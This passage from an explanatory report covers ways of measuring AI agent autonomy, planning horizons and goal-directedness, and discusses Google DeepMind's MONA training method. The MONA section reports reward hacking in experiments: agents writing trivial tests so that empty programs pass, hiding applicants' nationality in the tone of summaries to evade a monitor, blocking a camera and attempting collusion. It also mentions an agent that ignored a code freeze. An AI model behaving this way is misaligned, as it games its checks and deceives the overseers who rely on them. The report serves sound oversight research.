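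Other researchers include capability in their definition of autonomy. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task it can complete alone at a chosen success rate, and call this "a capability boundary". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades autonomy from 1 ("did not complete") to 5 ("autonomous completion"). An agent that works unsupervised for hours and then fails therefore gets the lowest score, which is nearly the opposite of what an operator needs if they are worried about what agents do unsupervised.

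### Anthropic's field study

Tests can't show how people supervise agents in their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this using millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others come from the public API, which customers use to build their own agents. API traffic is more varied, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so the researchers analyzed each tool call in isolation. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, and Claude classified it.

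For Claude Code, the main measure is the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. (METR's time horizon, a well-known benchmark figure, measures how long tasks would take a person, so the two aren't comparable.)

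Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the rise was smooth across model releases. Users may plausibly have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work, but the mix of users was also changing. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the user base doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers may be part of the reason. If so, the percentile can change even when no individual user supervises the agent differently.

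Users may also review an agent's actions during a turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and an approval does not end the turn. A 45-minute turn may therefore contain dozens of approvals or none, depending on the user's settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They therefore appear to give the agent more autonomy when it is measured by approvals, but less when it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

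Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less help, so these figures don't separate autonomy from capability.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval account for 11%. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A measure based only on the operator's settings would leave out the agent's questions. Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions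 or stop at the wrong moments, so more questions don't necessarily mean better oversight.

For the API, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to operate independently, so the scale combines discretion with human involvement. For example, a health check that runs unattended on a schedule may involve very little discretion. Anthropic did not give Claude fixed criteria for each level, and it treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute values.

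Claude also classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% as irreversible. When the researchers checked its work, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The true figure could still be higher, because customers may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

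Anthropic lists several other limitations. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. Agents that make more calls carry more weight in the sample. Some of the most alarming actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real.

### Later field data

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent check on Anthropic's findings. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasts about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes, which fits Anthropic's finding that most turns are short and a few are very long. But users interrupt more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asks for clarification (about 3%), which is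 the reverse of what Anthropic found. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the developers who volunteered may be unusual and the two studies may count different events as questions.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure once its turn ended. Most supervision in these sessions therefore happens between turns, and a study that counted only interruptions would miss it.

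Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting steps. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that each user prompt sets off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The average is about 8 when the user makes most decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude makes most decisions about what to do. It also rises with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about 5 for novices to 12 for experts. Some of that difference may arise because experts give clearer instructions, not because they supervise less closely.

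A developer assigns GitHub's Copilot agent a task, and the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone can merge into the project or reject. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests. The median first run was 35 iterations. Each iteration is a round of reasoning that may include several actions, so a run can have considerably more actions than iterations. In 58% of cases, nobody gave the agent any further instructions.

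That 58% overstates the share of fully autonomous work. More than a third of those pull requests were never merged, and in some of them the developer gave up on the agent's version and wrote another. Of the merged ones, 38% contained extra changes by the developer. The agent's session logs show no intervention in these cases because the developer fixed the code herself instead of asking the agent to. Sohail and colleagues found this out only by also checking the record of changes to the code.

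OpenAI has published running times for its agent Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, employees recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the measure adds up agents working in parallel. It leaves out gaps of more than 30 minutes, when the agent is usually waiting for its user. The total describes how much work people delegate, but it doesn't show much about how closely they check that work. Three agents running around the clock would produce about the same total whether they reported to someone every ten minutes or once a day.

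### Counting unreviewed steps

Counting steps between review points avoids some of these problems. For example, processing eight of the overdue invoices at five steps each takes the agent 40 steps. If the clerk reviews its work after steps 10 and 25, and the end of the job also counts as a review point, the agent runs for 10, 15 and 15 steps without review.

The longest run is a better summary than the average. If the clerk moved her second review from step 25 to step 11, the runs would be 10, 1 and 29 steps. The average would still be about 13, but the agent would have 29 steps in which to repeat a mistake.

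A serious weakness of this count is that it can fall when the agent becomes more autonomous. Suppose the agent writes a single script that reads the ledger, sends the emails and closes all eight invoices, and passes it to the script tool in one call. If a step is one tool call, the agent's longest unreviewed run has fallen from 15 steps to 1, yet the clerk has lost both of her chances to step in partway. She could insist on reading the script before it runs, but then she would be approving a plan and couldn't react if the third customer's balance turned out to be wrong. A company that capped unreviewed runs at 15 steps would reward agents for bundling their work this way.

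Raw action counts can also overstate how much an agent does. An agent that clicks through web pages may need hundreds of steps for a task that another completes with a few function calls. Wang and colleagues object to raw action counts for this reason and instead group small actions into meaningful steps, such as "edit layout and theme". Grouping corrects the overcounting of clicks, but it doesn't help when the log contains only one script call, because there is nothing to group.

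A more reliable method is to count changes in the systems where they take effect. The mail server records eight emails and the ledger records eight closed invoices, whether the agent made sixteen calls or one. The company can do this only for systems whose records it can read, and it has to decide which changes matter, since sending a reminder is less serious than canceling a debt.

Weighting the changes by consequence takes care of that. Suppose reading and checking count for 0, an email or a confirmation for 1, and a credit note for 10, and that the agent issues credit notes for the last three invoices:

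| Run | Tool calls | Changes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–10 | 10 | 2 emails, 2 confirmations | 4 |
| Steps 11–25 | 15 | 3 emails, 3 confirmations | 6 |
| Steps 26–40 | 15 | 3 emails, 3 credit notes | 33 |
| Everything in one script | 1 | 8 emails, 5 confirmations, 3 credit notes | 43 |

The two 15-step runs no longer look alike, and bundling the work into a script now raises the longest run from 33 to 43 instead of lowering it to 1. The table also gives the clerk a reason to move a review into the last run, before the credit notes.

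The weights are judgments, however. If the 0.8% of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample is roughly typical, a weighted total will depend mostly on a few steps and on whether someone has classified them correctly. Adding up weights also misses the harm that steps can do in combination. Reading the customer list is harmless and so is sending an email, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. A weighted total also rises when the company lets the agent issue larger credit notes, even if the clerk reviews its work just as often, because the total measures how much could go wrong between reviews. That depends on access as well as autonomy, so a careful operator would also report the unweighted count of changes.

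### What a valid measure holds constant

A measure of autonomy, like a level on an autonomy scale, should stay the same when the agent only gains a tool or a better model. It should change when someone adds or removes a review point, or when the agent starts asking more or fewer questions. To compare two arrangements fairly, an evaluator therefore has to hold constant the agent's access, its model, the tasks, the rule for counting steps, and how the person on call responds.

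Turn length fails this test because it depends on speed. Anthropic mentions a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes, even though the agent would take the same steps under the same supervision. In field data in general, tasks, tools and settings all vary at once because users choose them. This makes it hard to isolate the effects of autonomy, though the data are still good for finding out how much autonomy people give agents in practice.

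The second purpose requires an experiment. The accounts company could make three copies of its ledger and give the same agent the same 40 invoices on each. The clerk would approve every step on the first copy, review each invoice on the second, and read a report at the end on the third. She would follow a written rule when answering questions. The company would then compare the errors and report success separately, so that a failed job didn't count as a supervised one.

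In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) score autonomy from three kinds of logged interaction: an agent receives a task to do by itself, consults somebody about it, or shares the work. The agent may be consulting another agent, so the score doesn't measure human involvement. They compared the scores with costs in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each business orders stock from the next. The link was weak overall, and they conclude that autonomy is "orthogonal to capability". But more autonomy helped the businesses upstream and hurt those nearer the customer. Opposite effects like these can largely cancel out in an average, so autonomy could still matter a good deal at each position in the chain.

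## Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

Two agents can consult the clerk equally often and still differ in how far ahead they look. Researchers discuss this difference in terms of an agent's "horizon", but they use the word for at least four things:

| Horizon | What it is | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | How quickly a reward loses weight the later it arrives | The developer's choice in training |
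| Training horizon | How many steps of later outcomes count for or against an action in training | The developer's choice in training |
| Planning horizon | How far into the future the consequences lie that the agent takes into account when choosing an action | The trained model, its instructions and the situation |
| Task horizon | The length of task the agent can finish, in human working time | The agent's capability |

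A company that wants its agent to plan less far ahead needs to shorten the agent's planning horizon, but developers can directly set only the discount factor and the training horizon. Most of the publicity goes to a different measure, the task horizon.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known horizon figures. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve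 predicts a 50% chance of success.

The figure doesn't measure the agent's own running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR states that the figure is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Because the agent works alone in every test, a higher score reflects greater capability rather than more freedom.

METR also doesn't count repetition toward a task's length. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task. If each of the 40 overdue invoices would take the clerk ten minutes, the whole job counts as a ten-minute task, even though it would take her nearly seven hours and the agent could take 200 steps without review.

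The figures have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the previous version, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

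The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

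An operator deciding how long to leave an agent alone would want a reliability well above 50%, but that is hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Faisal cites a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published, which puts the 80% horizon on real workplace tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times higher.

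None of these numbers measures how far ahead an agent plans. An agent could finish a week of debugging by fixing each error as it comes up, and an agent that fails at most hour-long tasks could still consider next year's customers when it writes emails.

### Discounting later rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. To decide how much a later reward should count, developers multiply it by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

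value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one (0.9⁵⁰), and with γ = 0.99 it counts about 61% as much. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the "effective horizon", which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

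An agent still counts rewards beyond its effective horizon. In both examples, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, and a large enough reward can make up for any delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has to be about 194 times as large as an immediate one to count equally.

Suppose many of the company's invoices go overdue because a faulty template prints the wrong bank details. The accounts agent can press customers to pay now, which brings in $10,000 immediately, or write a script to repair the template, which brings in $40,000 fifty steps later. The agent has the same tools and credentials in both cases.

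| Discount factor | Pressing customers now | Repairing the template | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | $10,000 | about $206 | Press customers |
| γ = 0.99 | $10,000 | about $24,200 | Repair the template |

The choice flips at a γ of about 0.973, an effective horizon of 37 steps. A shorter horizon makes the agent a worse bookkeeper here, but a longer one can encourage it to game its reward. If the company rewards the agent for keeping the number of overdue invoices low, the agent could change the payment terms from 30 days to 90. Few invoices would then be overdue for a while, but the company would get its money later. Both the repair and this change in terms take a step now for a later payoff, and discounting weights payoffs by their delay, regardless of whether the company wants them. A γ that makes the repair attractive can therefore make the change in terms attractive too.

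Discounting also applies per step rather than per day. If the agent bundles 50 tool calls into a single script, a reward that was 50 steps away is now one step away and keeps 90% of its weight even at γ = 0.9. Because γ is set during training, a company that rents a finished model can't change it.

### MONA: approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The method could separate a real repair from reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that earn the high reward only when combined, such as loosening the payment terms and then taking no action on the invoices.

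Training with MONA works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step and receives any immediate reward for it.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the job. She does this without seeing how it turns out. Her estimate is the approval.
3. Training adjusts the agent according to the sum of the immediate reward and the approval.
4. No later reward counts toward that step.

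Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, whereas MONA maximizes r₀ + approval. This sets γ to 0, or equivalently the training horizon to one step, and adds the overseer's judgment of an action's future effects to the reward. Repairing the template earns approval because the clerk can see why it helps. Changing the payment terms earns approval only if she thinks it is a good idea, and the agent gets no reward for the resulting drop in overdue invoices.

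Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the state and reward of its current step. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent may still learn to fool the overseer. They also prove that MONA can do more than imitate its overseer. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

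This approval happens during training and doesn't add a review point in deployment. The company would still have to decide how often the clerk checks the trained agent's work.

### The three experiments

The first experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got a lower reward in training but did better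 on high-quality tests that it never saw.

In the second experiment, the same model judged invented loan applications. It first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any hint of it, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor almost never penalized. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't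 change.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers could vary the training horizon from one step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it did the task well without hacking at some horizons.

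A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as hiding their price limits in the size of their bids, but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

The evidence is fairly good that MONA removes the particular hacks these environments make easy. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to start as a "bad programmer" so it would have room to improve. These conditions are very different from those of an agent that takes 200 steps through a real ledger.

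### Costs, and a small follow-up

An agent under MONA can learn only what its overseer thinks is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. Similarly, the accounts agent wouldn't learn any improvement to the billing process that the clerk couldn't recognize.

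Letting the overseer see how an action turns out before she approves it undermines the method. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached from each summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because those summaries now earned more approval. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent accordingly is using ordinary reinforcement learning. The clerk therefore has to judge the template repair on its merits, without waiting to see whether the $40,000 arrives.

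MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write a program that looks up the expected answers. The designers have to keep steps small enough for someone to evaluate. As before, the accounts agent's scripts are a problem because one script can contain the whole hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. He replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking, and rewarded the agent with the difference between them. He compared his best run with the data that the original researchers had released:

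| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row is new evidence, since Heath took the others from the released data without retraining those agents. His zero is weak evidence of safety because blocking the camera takes some competence, and an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat by pushing in two. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original work, so longer training might have produced a useful agent or one that had learned to cheat.

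In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind advised against using their own method, MONA, on the systems of the day. They judged those systems too weak, and their work too low in stakes, to justify the loss in performance, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a monitor can teach the agent to evade it, as happened with the loans. The researchers expected MONA to become more valuable as people lose the ability to judge an agent's results, so their advice won't hold indefinitely. METR's figures suggest that agents have since moved on to much longer work.

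### Whether short training gives short plans

MONA shortens the training horizon but isn't meant to shorten the planning horizon. An agent trained this way would still repair the template to help with next month's invoices if the overseer had approved of such foresight. It would learn that foresight from the overseer's approval rather than from later rewards. A company that wants an agent to ignore next month would have to leave out the approval or have the overseer judge only immediate results, and even that might not work.

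Language models are a good reason for doubt. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the first phase of training teaches these models only to predict the next fragment of text, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which indicates that it had chosen the last word in advance and written the line to fit.

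The experiment shows that a model can aim at a later result while producing its output one small piece at a time, though the model planned only a handful of words ahead, far less than months of invoices. It doesn't show that next-word prediction alone produced the planning, because Anthropic had also trained the model further on the quality of whole answers. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people who plan years ahead. An accounts agent could learn from that text to reason about next year's customers as businesspeople do, even if no reward ever taught it to.

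Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives no guarantee. A model whose developers give it a consistent character may pursue aims its rewards never encouraged. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model can learn to optimize within a single session, whatever the horizon of its training. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, the best possible result, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly. The one-step agent succeeds by luck, but a short-sighted agent could also complete the first half of a reward hack by luck and then need very little foresight to finish it.

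An agent's training horizon doesn't establish how far ahead it plans, so an evaluator has to infer that from its behavior. In the loan experiment, the researchers tested whether the ordinary agent's summaries depended on what it would do in the next step by having a frozen model make the decisions instead. They found that the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that did need coordination. The test works because the task has only two steps and the researchers knew what to look for.

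A more general test would offer an agent the same choice at different delays. The evaluator could tell the accounts agent that pressing customers brings in $10,000 now and that the repair brings in $40,000 after 10, 50 or 200 steps, and note the delay at which its choice changes. An agent that switches at 50 steps behaves as if its γ were about 0.973, and one that holds out until 200 steps behaves as if it were about 0.993. The delay has to be the only thing that varies. If the agent doubts that the repair will work, its uncertainty will look like short-sightedness. If its instructions say to collect the money this week, the test will measure obedience instead. An agent might also choose differently with real money than with sums an evaluator describes.

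For the same reason, telling an agent to consider only the invoice in front of it is a weak limit, like the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored. A cap on steps or running time is firmer, but it limits how long the agent works, not how far ahead it plans. An agent with one step left could still change the payment terms for the next year.

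## Measuring an agent's freedom to choose its means

An agent has no discretion when a developer has chosen its tools and their order in advance, and it gains discretion as the developer prescribes less. Mitchell and colleagues' levels rank agents this way, but a rank doesn't measure how much freedom an agent has at each step.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that writes its own search queries from users' questions. The new version was more adaptable but less repeatable. Eight of the 35 worried that they couldn't reproduce what their agents did, partly because an agent may choose different tools and plans in similar situations. A measure of discretion could naturally start with this variation.

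### Discretion as uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator knows the agent's instruction and its situation at some step. The less she can predict the next action, the more of the choice seems to lie with the agent. Information theory measures this uncertainty as conditional entropy, in bits:

H(A | instruction, state) = −Σ p(a | instruction, state) log₂ p(a | instruction, state)

Here A is the next action, p(a | instruction, state) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the sum is over all available actions. The evaluator then averages this over the instructions and states that the agent encounters. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity as the entropy of an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

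If the agent is equally likely to pick any of four tools, it has 2 bits of discretion per step. A fixed workflow has 0, because the next action is certain. An agent that picks the ledger reader 97% of the time and each of three other tools 1% of the time has about 0.24 bits, although it has the same permissions as the 2-bit agent. Permissions still limit discretion, since an agent with four tools can't exceed 2 bits per choice of tool. The bits add up over a run, so five free choices among four tools total 10 bits, or 1,024 equally likely sequences.

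To estimate the probabilities, an evaluator can run the agent many times from the same state and count its choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this by running GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, ten times on each of a set of grid mazes. They couldn't use the model's own probabilities because, after reasoning its way to a move, it gives that move a probability close to 1. Ten runs are enough to find common choices but not rare ones. A tool that an agent picks 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of never appearing in ten runs.

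The evaluator must also decide which actions count as different. If every wording of an email counts as a separate action, differences in wording will far outweigh the choice between sending a reminder and canceling a debt.

A more basic flaw is that random behavior also scores high. An agent that picks uniformly at random among four tools gets the full 2 bits. In the maze tests, entropy rose as the mazes became larger and more cluttered, while the share of good moves fell, so the higher scores probably reflected confusion. The measure also fails to distinguish an agent that thinks carefully and always arrives at the same best tool from a fixed workflow, since both score 0.

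### Separating choice from chance

Research on artificial life offers one repair. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, measure how far an agent's present internal state determines its next one, beyond what the history of its environment already explains:

Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

S is the agent's internal state, E is the state of its environment, and m is how many earlier steps of the environment the evaluator takes into account. The first term is the evaluator's uncertainty about the agent's next state when she knows only the environment. The second is her remaining uncertainty when she also knows the agent's present state. An agent that rolls a four-sided die at every step scores 0, because both terms are 2 bits. An agent that follows its own plan, which nobody could infer from the environment, can score 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

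This formula suits an agent that can't influence its environment. For one that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues drop the history and use A* = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ). The accounts agent is in between, because it and its customers react to each other, so an evaluator can't tell from observation alone which side caused a pattern. A causal version of the measure can often identify the cause, but the evaluator has to know how the parts of the system interact.

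The repair removes pure chance from the score but rewards fixed routines. Even though a developer chose every step, a script that cycles through five steps regardless of what the ledger contains scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, because each step perfectly predicts the next.

The score also depends on memory. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) examined 97 tiny neural networks that had evolved to follow a path. The networks scored close to 0 when the signs for left and right never changed, and about 1 bit when they had to relearn the signs' meaning each time. One bit is enough to remember which sign means left. But that bit came from the environment, and it might disappear from the score if the evaluator included a longer history. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise, the problem it was meant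 to solve.

The measures also require a great deal of data. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied them to agents in small simulated worlds, such as a five-by-five grid with food in the corners. The calculations required knowing how often each combination of the agent's present state, its next state and the environment's state occurred. A language-model agent's state includes everything in its working text, so the same state hardly ever recurs, and an evaluator can't estimate these frequencies without first grouping states into a few broad types.

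Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, gets by with less. His method needs only a series of numbers recorded over time, such as the number of emails the agent sends each hour. The evaluator predicts the series twice, first from the environment's past alone and then from the environment's past together with the agent's own:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the agent's past ÷ error variance with it)

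If including the agent's past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the past doesn't help, as with a die, the score is 0. Seth tested the measure on simulated predators and prey, and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. The approach is closely related to the information-theoretic one. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the underlying measures of influence are equivalent for data that follow a bell curve. The approach therefore shares the clockwork problem, because a program that sends a batch of emails every night at nine is easy to predict from its own past. It is also hard to apply to choices among tools, which are categories rather than quantities.

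### Goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues look for purpose instead of self-determination. They count an agent as directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its actions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, U, which scores outcomes.
2. Build models of agents that pursue U with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the model picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a), where a larger β means greater competence.
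3. Find the β that best predicts the real agent's actions.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform random guess.

In symbols, with k available actions and the average taken over the agent's real behavior:

goal-directedness = maximum over β of the average of [log p_β(action | state) − log(1/k)]

For a run of several decisions, the evaluator adds up the terms. In the paper's main example, a mouse can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.19, and if it always does, 0.69. The paper uses natural logarithms. Converted to bits, the scores are easy to compare with the mouse's entropy:

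| Chance of moving toward the cheese | Entropy | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two columns add up to 1 bit in this example, so goal-directedness rises by as much as discretion, measured by entropy, falls. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit for goal-directedness, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

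To compute the measure, the evaluator must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, so logs alone are not enough. The computation may be infeasible for large problems. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any agent that behaves consistently is perfectly "directed" toward performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless.

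Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures mix up effort and ability. They define goal-directedness as how fully an agent uses the capabilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

Suppose random actions would settle 4 invoices, tests of the agent's separate skills indicate that it could settle 34, and it actually settles 28. Its score is (28 − 4) ÷ (34 − 4) = 0.8. The score requires results on the whole task and on each of its parts, which are much easier to get than a full list of internal states.

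Researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

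An operator shouldn't read a low score as a sign of safety. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent must be strongly goal-directed before it will use unethical means to a distant end, and that people often want an agent to be only partly goal-directed, so that it makes money but not by fraud. The models in these tests scored low because they took measurements carelessly, which doesn't mean they would be careful about the means they use.

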